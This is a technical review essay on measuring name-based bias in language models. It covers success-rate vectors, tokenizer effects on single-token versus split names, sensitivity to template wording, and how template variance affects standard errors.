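SR(w, n) is the number of distractors containing w that the model chose when the name was n, divided by the total number of distractors containing w that it was shown with n.

With the name Nichelle, 183 of the 5,457 distractors containing "violent" fooled the model, a rate of 3.35%. An and Rudinger report 3.28%, which would correspond to 179 successes, so one of their figures must be slightly wrong. The error is in an illustration and does not affect the main result.

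BERT's distractors contained 736 words that were common enough to use. A name's success-rate vector lists its success rate for each of these words. The model makes similar mistakes with names that have similar vectors.

### Sorting names by their mistakes

To test whether two cells of names differ, An and Rudinger pick three names at random from each cell and average their vectors to get that cell's centroid. They then assign every name in the two cells to the nearer centroid and count how many are matched to their own cell.

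They describe 0.5 as the ideal accuracy, but the procedure pushes accuracy slightly above that. The six names used to form the centroids are also sorted, and each tends to be closer to the centroid it helped form. Two cells of 30 names that did not differ could therefore score about 0.55.

An and Rudinger address this with a permutation test like WEAT's. They shuffle the names between the two cells 10,000 times, choosing new centroids and sorting the names again each time, and count how often the shuffled accuracy is higher than the accuracy for the real cells.

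Of the 276 possible pairs of cells, 72 differ in only one of the three factors (36 in race, 12 in gender and 24 in token length), so they test that factor with the other two held fixed. Almost all accuracies were close to 1, and nearly all p-values were below 0.001. The method perfectly separated single-token Black and White female names, so token length cannot explain that result. It also separated one-token Black female names from three-token ones, even though race and gender were the same. However, it could not separate single-token Asian male and female names.

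The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker, possibly because some of their cells were small. For example, there were only eight single-token Hispanic female names. Another possible cause is that their tokenizers can split a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it. An and Rudinger report that both tokenizers split Nancy into "N" and "ancy", which may be true only at the start of a text. If An and Rudinger counted the tokens of isolated names, some names may have had a different number of tokens in the actual questions.

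### How large is a perfectly separable difference?

An accuracy near 1 shows that two groups of names differ, but a small difference on each word can produce it when the method combines hundreds of words. Suppose the two groups' average success rates differ by 0.4 within-group standard deviations on every word. With one word, the best cut-off would sort about 58% of the names correctly. With 736 independent words and centroids based on three names each, the accuracy would be about 99%. This is only an illustration, because real success rates aren't independent when one distractor contains several words.

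SODAPOP reported effect sizes for individual words, but it used an older list of names and did not control for token length. A different sorting method put 90% of the White and Black female names in the right group, yet "violent" succeeded only 3.9% more often with the Black names, relative to the average rate. If that average were 3.35%, as for Nichelle, the gap would be 0.13 percentage points, or about 7 of 5,457 distractors.

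The direction of the differences was also mixed. "Dead" and "violent" were among the five distractor words that most favoured the Black female names, but so were "innocent" and "ally". When An and colleagues compared White male and female names, "pregnant" and "mother" were more successful with the male names. Perhaps these words were easy for the model to reject for women in some situations, but An and colleagues do not explain the pattern. A difference in success rates therefore does not necessarily reflect a stereotype.

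The single-question results were more worrying. In one situation that An and colleagues examined separately, "vicious" and "brutal" caused mistakes about 7% more often with Black female names, and "educated" caused them about 7% more often with White ones. But these are relative differences, so their practical importance depends on how often the model makes the mistake at all.

Jeoung and colleagues measured the effect on answers to ordinary Social IQa questions with the original answer choices. They used the same common and rare names as in their comparison of embeddings, and changed the pronouns to fit. After training on the task, none of their three models showed a significant difference in accuracy. (Only BERT had shown one before, when the layer that chooses the answer was still untrained.)

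They also measured agreement, the probability that two names from the same list lead to the same answer. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ of N names lead to the three possible answers, then

agreement = [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + n₃(n₃ − 1)] / [N(N − 1)].

For the trained models, agreement was 1.2% to 2.2% higher among common names than among rare ones, and all three differences were significant. Names can therefore affect individual answers without noticeably changing accuracy, though the effect here was small.

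### Frequency and spelling remain

An and Rudinger did not vary name frequency independently of token length. Single-token names are usually more common, as in Wolfe and Caliskan's data, so comparing one-token with two-token names also compares common names with rare ones. Comparing two-token with three-token names is better, because An and Rudinger found similar frequency distributions for names split into several pieces, but they didn't match individual names by frequency. Comparisons by race have the same problem, because White and Black names of one token can still differ in frequency or in how many famous people have them.

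Spelling may also help to separate the groups. Latisha, Lakisha and Latoya share sequences of letters, and a tokenizer may give such names some of the same pieces. Two groups of three-token names could then differ because each has its own typical pieces. This would still be unequal treatment by race, but it would not require the model to infer the bearer's race. Shared pieces cannot explain the perfect separation of single-token Black and White female names, since those names have no tokens in common.

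Jeoung and colleagues chose their names by frequency, but token length varied with frequency. Their rare names also include Leuven and Navajo, which are rarely given to babies but are common in text as the names of a city and a people. Separating all these factors requires matching names one by one, which a 2026 study attempted for token length.

### Balancing the names in training

To find out where the differences came from, An and Rudinger copied the Social IQa training questions with new names until all racial groups, genders and token lengths appeared equally often, which enlarged the training set sixteenfold. A BERT model trained on this set still produced highly separable success-rate vectors. They concluded that the differences arose mainly in BERT's original training and that later training did not easily override them.

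The conclusion is plausible, but separability is a poor measure of improvement. If balancing had halved a gap from 0.8 to 0.4 standard deviations on every word, the accuracy in the earlier illustration would still be about 99%. An and Rudinger could have shown whether balancing narrowed the gaps by reporting the average gaps before and after.

SODAPOP offers some evidence that gaps can also stay about the same size. An and colleagues applied a method that removes racial information from BERT's embeddings. The relative difference for "violent" between Black and White female names was 3.9% before and 4.1% after, and sorting accuracy stayed at 90%.

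Winogrande training, by contrast, had cut the large RoBERTa's flip rate to a quarter of what it was after SQuAD training. The two results don't necessarily conflict. In Winogrande, the model often has to choose between two names by their roles, so training directly penalises a preference for one of them. In Social IQa, it chooses between descriptions, and training on more names does not specifically make it reject "violent" equally often for each name. Testing both kinds of training on the same measure would show whether this explains the difference.

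### Models since 2023

An and Rudinger tested only models from 2018 and 2019. Their BERT had 110 million parameters and answered 60.5% of the original Social IQa questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Testing one model took about a week on 30 graphics processors, so larger models would need a lot of computing time. The exact success rates don't help much in predicting what a 2026 model does, but the confounds are the same.

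Recent tests suggest that a name's effect depends on the task. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) put names from several languages into the same English prompts and found that factual recall was largely stable across name origins. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) varied how questions referred to the same person or thing. Across 13 models, changes in capitals, punctuation or accents affected answers less than alternative names and abbreviations did. These changes often alter how a tokenizer splits a name, so the result is mild evidence that a different split alone affects answers less than a different name does.

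*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), which tests whether models can detect mock politeness, found larger effects. It replaced the characters' names in 508 questions about dialogue scenes but kept their ranks, relationships and words. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points in four of the five models tested, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The fifth, which the researchers had trained for the task, kept its overall accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the original names helped the models recall the stories, much as "Donald" led GPT-2 to "Trump".

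## Matched names stored as one token or as several

A tokenizer may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee", even though a reader hardly notices the difference between the two names. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) asked whether names that look well matched for a bias test are still comparable after tokenization. An and Rudinger had grouped names by token length. Nayeem and Rafiei instead used a method they call NameTrace, in which they paired individual names and looked for differences inside the model before it gives an answer.

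### Which names are single tokens

Of 497,583 first names, most of them from Florida's voter register of June 2022, only 4,052 were single tokens in the tokenizers of all 12 models tested, and 23,095 were single tokens in at least one. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the fewest single-token names, 4,998, and Aya had the most, 20,020.

A name passed if at least one of eight versions, which differed in capitalization and in whether a space came first, was a single token. Mark would therefore pass because of the verb "mark". In the middle of a sentence, a name usually has a capital letter and follows a space. Llama's tokenizer keeps 5,148 names whole in that form, compared with 9,131 in at least one form. For DeepSeek, the count in that form is zero. A vocabulary without even " John" would be very odd, so the test probably mishandled DeepSeek's spaces. If so, 4,052 is too low.

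To compare groups, Nayeem and Rafiei used 7,469 names, each shared by at least 100 registered voters. At least 70% of the people with each name had to share a gender, and at least 70% had to share a racial or ethnic group.

| Names associated with | Number | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
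| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Asian women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

They then adjusted for the names' frequency and length. The odds that a name was a single token in at least one tokenizer were 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for White-associated ones, and 3.36 times as high for male-associated names as for female-associated ones. (Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't.) If half of the White-associated names of a given frequency and length are single tokens, an odds ratio of 0.42 implies that about 30% of similar Black-associated names are.

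Without the adjustment, the shares give odds ratios of 0.24 and 2.9. Frequency and length therefore seem to explain part of the racial gap but none of the gender gap.

However, "frequency" here means the number of Florida voters with a name, whereas tokenizers are trained on text. Most use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text until the vocabulary is full. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this rule to infer what kinds of text a tokenizer was trained on, since each merged pair must have been the most common one at that point. A name that has its own token was therefore usually common in that text. If people write more about men than about women, male names will be more common in text than their voter counts suggest, and the 3.36 may partly reflect that.

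### Two hundred pairs

For the main experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei used three models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3B. They paired names that were single tokens in all three with names that all three tokenizers split into two or three pieces. Both names in a pair came from the same one of the eight groups in the table. Within each group, they looked for pairs with a low value of

|Δ log voters| + 0.25 · |Δ length| + 1.5 · |Δ race share| + 1.5 · |Δ gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ,

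where Δ is the difference between the two names and a share is the proportion of a name's bearers who belong to the group.

Suppose two names have 400 and 500 voters, five and six letters, race shares of 80% and 86%, gender shares of 98% and 96%, and the same first letter. With natural logarithms, the score is 0.22 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.59. One extra letter adds about as much to the score as having 28% more voters. Emily and Emilee would probably not qualify as a pair, because Emily is much more common. If Emily had 30 times as many voters as Emilee, the first term alone would be 3.4.

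They kept the 25 best pairs in each group, 200 in all, and assigned them alternately to two sets. They used the 100 development pairs to choose the adjectives and the layer for the measurement, and the 100 evaluation pairs to produce the results. This split prevents a researcher from picking a measure that happens to suit the names being tested, but it leaves only 12 or 13 evaluation pairs per group. The paper doesn't report how large the remaining differences within pairs were, so the single-token names may still have been slightly more common on average.

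### A score from adjectives

Each prompt describes a role, gives a name and a short dossier, and ends with "In one adjective, [name] seems". One of the four tasks is helping a committee review fellowship applicants, and the others concern a software internship, a medical assessment and a small-business loan. Each task has a strong, a borderline and a weak dossier, which are the same for both names in a pair.

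Nayeem and Rafiei did not use the word the model would produce next. They took its internal state at an intermediate layer and converted that into probabilities for a short list of adjectives. The score of a name is

S(name) = Σ P(a | name) · w(a), summed over the adjectives a,

where w(a) is a weight based on SentiWordNet, a dictionary that rates how positive or negative words are. For the medical task they reversed the signs, so "worried" has a weight of +4.06 and a higher score means more concern about the patient.

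Here is an example with real weights from the fellowship task but invented probabilities.

| Adjective | Weight | Probability for the single-token name | Probability for the split name |
|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 5.00 | 30% | 27% |
| competent | 2.92 | 30% | 30% |
| promising | 0.94 | 20% | 23% |
| lacking | −3.13 | 20% | 20% |

The scores are 1.94 and 1.82, a gap of 0.12. Both names get a favourable adjective 80% of the time, so the whole gap comes from three percentage points that moved from "promising" to "excellent".

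Some of the weights are strange. "Outstanding" gets 2.03, less than "competent", perhaps because the dictionary also covers the sense of "unpaid", as in outstanding debts. A model would therefore raise a person's score by describing them as competent instead of outstanding.

Averaged over the three models, the single-token names scored higher on all four tasks. The gap was 0.131 for the fellowship, 0.072 for hiring, 0.059 for the medical assessment and 0.051 for the loan, and all four 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. Without the weights, the four gaps in probability were almost equal, between 0.022 and 0.027, so the fellowship gap looks much larger mainly because of the weights on its adjectives.

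### Nearly all of it comes from Qwen

| | Fellowship | Hiring | Medical concern | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.003 |
| Average, intermediate layer | 0.131 | 0.072 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Average, output | −0.027 | −0.100 | −0.213 | 0.081 |

Qwen accounts for more than 90% of every pooled gap. Without it, the averages would be about 0.014, 0.009, 0.004 and zero. Llama's gaps are small but consistently positive, while Ministral's are mixed. Nayeem and Rafiei report that the pooled gap is positive in all eight demographic groups on every task, but these averages also include Qwen. When they separated the models, the loan gap was positive in only 15 of 24 combinations of model and group.

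The gap is 0.366 in Qwen and 0.026 in Llama, but these figures may be on different scales, so it is hard to say whether Qwen really treats the two kinds of name more differently than Llama does. The measurement resembles the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to an earlier layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically gives some words more probability than the final layer does, and that the kind of information it extracts varies across models and layers.

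The results also depend on the layer. For each model, Nayeem and Rafiei chose the layer with the strongest signal across tasks on the development pairs, which was layer 18 for Qwen. In an extension to eight models, which required slightly different adjectives and fewer pairs, they measured Qwen at layer 30. The medical gap rose from 0.170 to 0.984, and the loan gap fell from 0.154 to −0.070 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

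Further training can change the gaps too, even though the tokenizer stays the same. The medical gap was 1.539 in the base version of Qwen and −0.056 in the version later trained to follow instructions. The best layer also moved from 32 to 18, so some of the change may come from measuring at a different layer. But splitting a name does not by itself determine the direction of the gap.

### The gaps reverse at the output

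Nayeem and Rafiei also applied the same score to the models' final next-word probabilities. As the last row of the table shows, the fellowship gap was no longer distinguishable from zero, and the hiring and medical gaps changed sign. The models now leaned towards more favourable adjectives for split names in hiring and more concern about patients with split names.

The reversal is clearer in the extension to eight models, which gives 32 gaps at each stage across four tasks. At the intermediate layer, 20 gaps were significantly positive and 4 were significantly negative, and at the output these counts were swapped.

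The paper describes this as later computation redirecting an internal signal, which may be right. But an auditor who saw only the intermediate results would expect Emilee to be at a disadvantage in hiring, whereas the model's next word would on average lean slightly in her favor. Even so, names matched on several visible properties can differ systematically at both stages. This is enough to make token length a confound in a test of bias, though auditors have to check its direction for each model and task.

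### Voter counts and training text

Nayeem and Rafiei treat single-token status only as a predictor of the gaps and do not claim that splitting a name causes them. They had no data on how often each name appeared in the models' training text.

The caution is necessary because names matched on number of voters probably still differ in how often they appear in the model's training text. If two names have the same number of voters but only one has its own token, that one was probably more common in the text used to train the tokenizer, and it is likely to be more common in the model's training text too. The pairs may therefore compare frequent names with rare ones, much as the earlier experiments on frequency did.

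Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, examined how the number of tokens in a word relates to translation accuracy. They used words for professions in German, Spanish and Hebrew, such as the German words for male and female doctors. Forms with fewer tokens tended to be translated more accurately, although the correlation was significant only in German. After they controlled for how often each form appeared in the training text, the number of tokens was not significantly related to accuracy in any of the languages. With only 45 to 67 pairs of words per language, they could have missed a small effect.

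Researchers could make the same adjustment for names if they used a model with public training text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes an index of OLMo-2's main training text that returns the exact count of any string in about thirty milliseconds. Looking up all 400 names would take around twelve seconds. The counts would omit the last stage of training and include people with the name as a surname, but they would still reflect the model's training text more closely than Florida's voter register does. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) had already related such counts to how OLMo and GPT-J represent facts.

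There is better evidence that tokenization itself can have an effect, though on a different outcome, the probability a model gives a string. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compares strings that just made it into a tokenizer's vocabulary with strings that just missed. The tokenizer adds strings one at a time and stops at a preset size, so the two groups should be much alike, and a jump in probability at the cutoff is probably due to having a single token. This made a string about 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million.

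This finding is about how readily a model produces a string, and it gives little evidence of how the model judges a person with that name. The same design could test judgments, but Lesci and colleagues had to train their own models because developers rarely publish which strings narrowly missed inclusion in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Their estimates also became unstable with fewer than about 500 strings, and few of the strings near any cutoff would be first names.

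Another test would be to give the model the same name in two forms, for example Emily as one token and as "Em" plus "ily". Only the tokens would change, while the name's frequency and famous bearers would stay the same. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models whole prompts split into unusual tokens, and the models kept between 73% and 93% of their normal performance on average. But the study also found that models perceive such text as containing misspellings. Emily in two unfamiliar tokens might therefore look like a typing error, while Emilee in its usual two tokens would not, so this test has a confound too.

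Matched names can also differ in other ways. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, collected more than 44,000 judgments of 600 full names and found that Americans use a name to infer income, education and citizenship as well as race. Nayeem and Rafiei did not match their pairs on income, education or citizenship. An unusual spelling may suggest a different social class or generation from the standard one, and a model could learn such associations from text whether or not its tokenizer splits the name.

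### Does the pattern carry over to new names?

To test whether the gaps depended on the particular names used, Nayeem and Rafiei averaged the gap across the development pairs for each combination of model, task and dossier, then subtracted that average from the gaps in the evaluation pairs. This removed 97% of the pooled fellowship gap, 88% of the hiring and medical gaps, and 73% of the loan gap. Across the 36 combinations, the development and evaluation gaps had a correlation of 0.992.

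Much of that correlation comes from differences between the models. In the table of gaps, the average is 0.22 for Qwen, 0.01 for Llama and roughly zero for Ministral. Replacing each of the 12 figures for these models with the model's average gives values that have a correlation of 0.90 with the originals. Large gaps for Qwen in both sets of names are therefore nearly enough to produce a very high correlation.

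Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, warn that pooling repeated measurements can confuse differences between units with patterns within them. They instead fit parallel lines, one for each unit, and measure how closely the data follow them. Here the units would be the three models, but the result would mostly describe Qwen, because about 99% of the within-model variation in the 12 figures comes from Qwen. Three separate correlations would be more informative.

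Nayeem and Rafiei partly addressed the problem. When they shuffled the development averages among tasks and dossiers within each model, the typical error rose from 0.009 to 0.036, so the pattern is more than a single offset for each model. But because the errors are in absolute units, Qwen dominates this test too, and the result doesn't show that the pattern carries over in Llama or Ministral.

A confound would also carry over from one set of pairs to the other. Both sets came from the same ranked lists, so if the single-token names in one set were more common in the training text than the multi-token names, the same was probably true in the other set.

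The average gap is also a poor predictor of the gap for any one pair. The confidence interval for Qwen's fellowship gap, from 0.265 to 0.472 with 100 pairs, implies a standard deviation of about 0.53 between pairs. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the pairs have a gap in the opposite direction to the average. Subtracting the average of 0.366 from each gap would centre the gaps on zero but leave them just as widely scattered, so an auditor can't use it to correct a comparison between two particular names.

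### Editing the model's state

In the last experiment, Nayeem and Rafiei changed the model's internal state directly. They gave the model two candidates with the same dossier and asked it to choose one. From the model's representations of favourable and unfavourable adjectives, they calculated a direction d, for example from less to more competent. They added a multiple of d to the state at the single-token name and subtracted it at the split name:

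new state (single-token name) = old state + αd
new state (split name) = old state − αd

The researchers then made the reverse edit and compared the models' choices. The probability of choosing the single-token name differed between the two edits by 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral. The choice shifted as expected for almost every pair. In Qwen and Llama, the edit had more effect than edits along random directions or directions from unrelated tasks. In Ministral, this was clear only when they made the edit two layers earlier.

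The experiment shows that the models can use this direction when they choose between candidates, but not that tokenization moves names along it. The researchers made the edits themselves, and the same edits would presumably work on two single-token names. Qwen and Llama responded almost equally to the edits, although Qwen's natural fellowship gap was 14 times Llama's. Comparing an edit with its reverse also cancels any preference the model already had, which is what an auditor would want to know.

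A closer test would move the split name only by the natural gap between the two names and check whether the choice changes. It still would not show whether splitting or exposure produced that gap.

### Choosing names for a test

Nayeem and Rafiei recommend that evaluators check how the model's tokenizer handles each name, then balance the groups for token length or report results separately for single-token and split names. This takes little work and is worth doing even if exposure is the real cause, because token length can then serve as a rough proxy for exposure.

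Using only single-token names would simplify the test but leave very few names for some groups. In the sample of 7,469 names, about 214 associated with White men are single tokens in all 12 tokenizers, compared with about 12 associated with Black women. Those 12 are probably among the best-known names in their group, so a test limited to them could miss how a model treats the other 867.

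## What happens when the templates are reworded

Nayeem and Rafiei ended every prompt with "In one adjective, [name] seems". The gaps they found might have been larger, smaller or reversed if the prompts had ended with "People describe [name] as". Using the same sentence for every name makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show that the result would hold with a different sentence.

To see why, split a name's score in a template into four parts:

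score = overall average + effect of the name + effect of the template + interaction.

Subtracting one name's score from another's in the same template removes the overall average and the effect of the template, but not the interaction, which is the part of a score specific to one name in one template. B's lower score in war sentences in the earlier example is an interaction. With only one template, a researcher can't separate the interaction from the effect of the name.

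### From "is" to "was"

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took 14 published templates for four tasks and reworded them by hand in 90 ways. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive voice, replaced words with synonyms or added a phrase. A small group of specialists voted on which versions to keep. They tested the smaller version of RoBERTa.

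The largest change came in a task where the model fills in a hidden gendered word, such as "he" or "she", rather than a name. The researchers checked whether the model linked each character trait on a list more strongly with the male word, after correcting for the model's general preference for either word. The table shows the percentage of traits for which it did.

| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
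|---|---|---|
| [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| [TARGET] was [ATTRIBUTE] | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| [TARGET] can be described as [ATTRIBUTE] | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of all four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The model seems to link most traits with women when the template uses "is" and with men when it uses "was". The 162% rise reported in the abstract is the change from 21.1% to the average of 55.3%. That average includes a rewording that lowered the score to 2.7%.

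But the percentages for positive and negative traits moved together and never differed by more than five points in the sentences shown, so none of these sentences suggests that the model associates one gender with much better traits than the other. The wording shifted nearly all traits towards men or women, which the correction should have prevented. Counting traits can also exaggerate such a shift. If most traits score just below zero, a slight increase in all the scores will push many of them above it.

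The abstract's other extreme, a fall of 81%, comes from an inference task. The model is given a sentence such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and classifies "The man bought a bagel" as following from it, contradicting it or neither (neutral). Neutral is always the correct answer. In the original template, the average probability of the neutral answer was 0.037 lower with female words than with male ones. Across three rewordings, it was on average 0.007 higher. The difference became 81% smaller in size and changed direction.

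The share of neutral answers changed more. It was 11.4 percentage points lower for female words in the original wording and 17.5 points higher in the passive version. Across the three rewordings, it averaged 2.8 points higher, with a standard deviation of 17.1. These figures imply differences of about +7 and −16 points for the other two rewordings, so the average is not close to any of the three.

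The results for sentiment were more stable. Seshadri and colleagues classified each template by which versions the model rated significantly more positively: male, female or neither. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed category, but only one reversed direction. Nine lost significance and three gained it, which can happen when a gap changes only slightly. In 28 of the 40, the model still rated the male versions significantly higher.

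In the toxicity task, rewording the templates lowered one measure of bias by 25% and raised another by 127%. The first adds up the gaps between each identity term's false-alarm rate and the overall rate, and the second does the same for the rate of missed toxic sentences. A single template supplied 72,000 of the 75,700 test sentences, so both totals depend mostly on how that template was worded.

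Each of the two extremes in the abstract comes from three or four rewordings of a single template. Some of these rewordings change the meaning. "She was kind" may imply that she no longer is, or that she has died. A model can reasonably respond to that difference, but it is hard to see why its response should depend on the person's gender.

### Two benchmarks rebuilt

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), Selvam, Dev and colleagues tested more models and rebuilt two whole benchmarks. In one of them, Winogender, a model has to identify whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The customer left the bartender a big tip because he was feeling generous." The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the answer changes when "he" becomes "she". Selvam and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, or added adjectives or irrelevant clauses such as "who just returned from the beach".

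| Version of Winogender | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA, small | UnifiedQA, base | UnifiedQA, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| Clause after the participant (the customer) | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Adjective after the occupation (the bartender) | 4.9% | 5.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

The large UnifiedQA model looks slightly less biased than the base one with the original wording, but much more biased when an adjective follows the occupation. The paper's text says this version makes the large model look less biased, which contradicts its results. The synonyms had less effect than the percentages suggest, because Winogender has only 240 pairs of "he" and "she" sentences. SpanBERT's rise from 5.8% to 7.9% means that its answer changed within 19 pairs instead of 14.

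A changed answer doesn't always reflect a stereotype about an occupation. If a model rates the customer and the bartender as almost equally likely, any small edit, including a different pronoun, can change its answer. Such near-ties may be more common in longer sentences. Selvam and colleagues also mention that a model may tend to link "she" to the nearest person in the sentence, whatever that person's job.

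The other benchmark, BiasNLI, supplied the inference template that Seshadri and colleagues reworded. Its score is the percentage of neutral answers, so a higher score means less bias. When Selvam and colleagues negated the verbs ("The doctor did not buy a bagel"), an ELMo-based model's score fell from 41.6% to 13.4%, while a RoBERTa model's rose from 15.3% to 20.0%. The ELMo model had scored as less biased than the RoBERTa model, and now it scored as more biased. Selvam and colleagues describe the ELMo model's change as a reduction in bias, although it is an increase on this scale.

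Part of this change may have nothing to do with gender. If the ELMo model handles negation badly, it will give fewer neutral answers for men and women alike. The percentage of neutral answers includes this effect of the template, but subtracting the male score from the female one would cancel it. Seshadri and colleagues did subtract the scores, so the reversal they found in the passive sentence is better evidence that wording can change how a model treats gender.

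Selvam and colleagues also kept the sentences fixed and varied the words inserted into them. They drew a random 10% of BiasNLI's 164 occupations 100 times and recalculated every model's score each time. The scores of three of the five models overlapped so much that their ranking depended on the draw. Scores varied less with samples of 25% or 50%. With a short list of names, the ranking of models could likewise depend on which names were chosen.

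### When the template itself is unusual

A template can also be ordinary for most groups and odd for one. Kohankhaki, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Reevaluating Bias Detection in Language Models*, used templates that state a person's race, such as a definition of a cartoonist with "White" or "Asian" placed before the noun. They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT and Llama 2 families to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. For each group they then calculated

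gap = the group's error rate − the average error rate of all groups,

where an error is a positive or neutral sentence that the model classifies as negative.

With templates developed at Amazon, the gap for White people was significantly above zero in most models. Every model also mistook sentences about White people for positive ones less often than average. The pattern was similar in two other sets of templates, and in some models the results for White and African American people looked alike.

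Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are really biased against White people. They point to reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention what is unusual and leave out what readers will assume. An English-language writer may mention a "female CEO" but call a man just a "CEO". If most training text comes from places where White people are the majority, it will seldom describe a cartoonist as White. The template then differs from the training text more for this group than for others.

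They present this as a hypothesis that needs further testing. Rarity could explain why a model makes more errors, but not why the errors are negative. Perhaps writers mention that someone is White mostly when they discuss racism or conflict, so the word has picked up negative associations. One could separate these explanations by testing another description that is equally rare in training text but usually appears in pleasant contexts.

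Either way, the errors would matter to someone whose system receives text that states people's race. But they don't show how the system treats the much larger amount of text about White people that doesn't mention their race.

This problem should affect names less, because writers name people of every group. But a similar mismatch could arise when a template uses a name where writers would normally leave it out or choose another form. American journalists often write "the economy" when they mean the American economy, so a sentence that names the United States may be less typical than the same sentence about Chad. News reports usually refer to politicians by surname, so a first name alone may look odd in a template about an election. A prompt that gives both a name and the person's race still has the original problem.

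### Thirty sentences and a choice of two names

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models which of two first names better fits a sentence such as "___ is filling out taxes for 2025." They wrote 30 sentences and collected 300,000 answers. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, with 60,000 answers each. The paper is also inconsistent about which versions of two models it tested. For example, one table lists a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and another lists it with 8 billion.

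The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half the comparisons used two names of the same gender from different decades, and the other half used a male and a female name from the same decade. The order of the names was random, which mattered because, other things being equal, the odds that a model chose the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times the odds that it chose the second. At 22 to 1, a model picks the first name about 96% of the time, so few of its answers depend on the names themselves.

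Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that the models favoured names that were female, older, popular and White, and that gender had the strongest effect. All five models favoured female names, but Llama slightly favoured younger names, and both Llama and Gemma slightly favoured names less associated with White people.

The preference also depended strongly on the sentence. "___ recently got in a fight with a spouse" drew more female names than the average sentence, while a sentence about friends playing with toys showed less bias. Some of this was intended, since Bhetwal and colleagues wrote the sentences to suggest a person's age or gender. Someone who "just celebrated a 45th birthday" was probably born around 1980, so a name from the 1980s is a sensible choice.

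The overall preference for older names therefore depends on the mix of sentences. Retirement savings, tax returns and a 20th school reunion all suggest an adult. If more of the sentences had been about starting high school, the models might have seemed to prefer younger names. The sentence about a fight with a spouse is more troubling, because nothing in it suggests a woman.

The statistical model includes a term for the sentence, but this term captures how the preference for the first or second position varies between sentences. To measure how the preference for female names varies, the model would need a separate gender effect for each sentence.

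### Names that break the grammar

In English, most first names fit into the same slot without other changes. In many other languages, other words in the sentence have to change with the name. Russian past-tense verbs agree with the gender of the subject, so "Anna said" and "Ivan said" need different verb forms. In French, the preposition depends on the country, as in "en France", "au Canada" and "à Cuba". Changing only the name would make the sentence ungrammatical for some names, and a gap in results between names might reflect that error.

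*MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a benchmark of geography questions in 17 languages, used three language models to correct the grammar around the names inserted into its templates. The models edited 16.2% of the questions. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), two bias tests in Spanish and Catalan, avoid some of these grammatical errors by putting the matching article into the slot along with the name or noun.

These repairs make the sentences natural again, but the words around the names are no longer identical, so a gap between "en France" and "au Canada" can't be attributed to the name alone. Sometimes a template can't be repaired and has to be replaced. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in 30 languages, uses templates that differ only in a pronoun for most of its languages. Seven have no suitable gendered pronoun and need a template with nouns instead.

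### Treating templates as a sample

Researchers usually want to know how a model treats names in general, not in the five sentences they happened to write. The five sentences are then a sample from a larger set, just as the names are, and the margin of error should reflect both. Suppose a researcher puts N names from each of two groups into the same T templates. The variance of the average gap is then

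variance = g/T + 2a/N + 2e/(N · T),

where g is the variance of the true gap from template to template, a is the variance between names within a group and e is the remaining variance of single scores. The square root of the result is the standard error. The table uses invented standard deviations of 0.10 for the gap across templates, 0.05 for names and 0.20 for the rest.

| Names per group | Templates | Scores per group | Standard error without g | Standard error with g |
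|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.006 | 0.045 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

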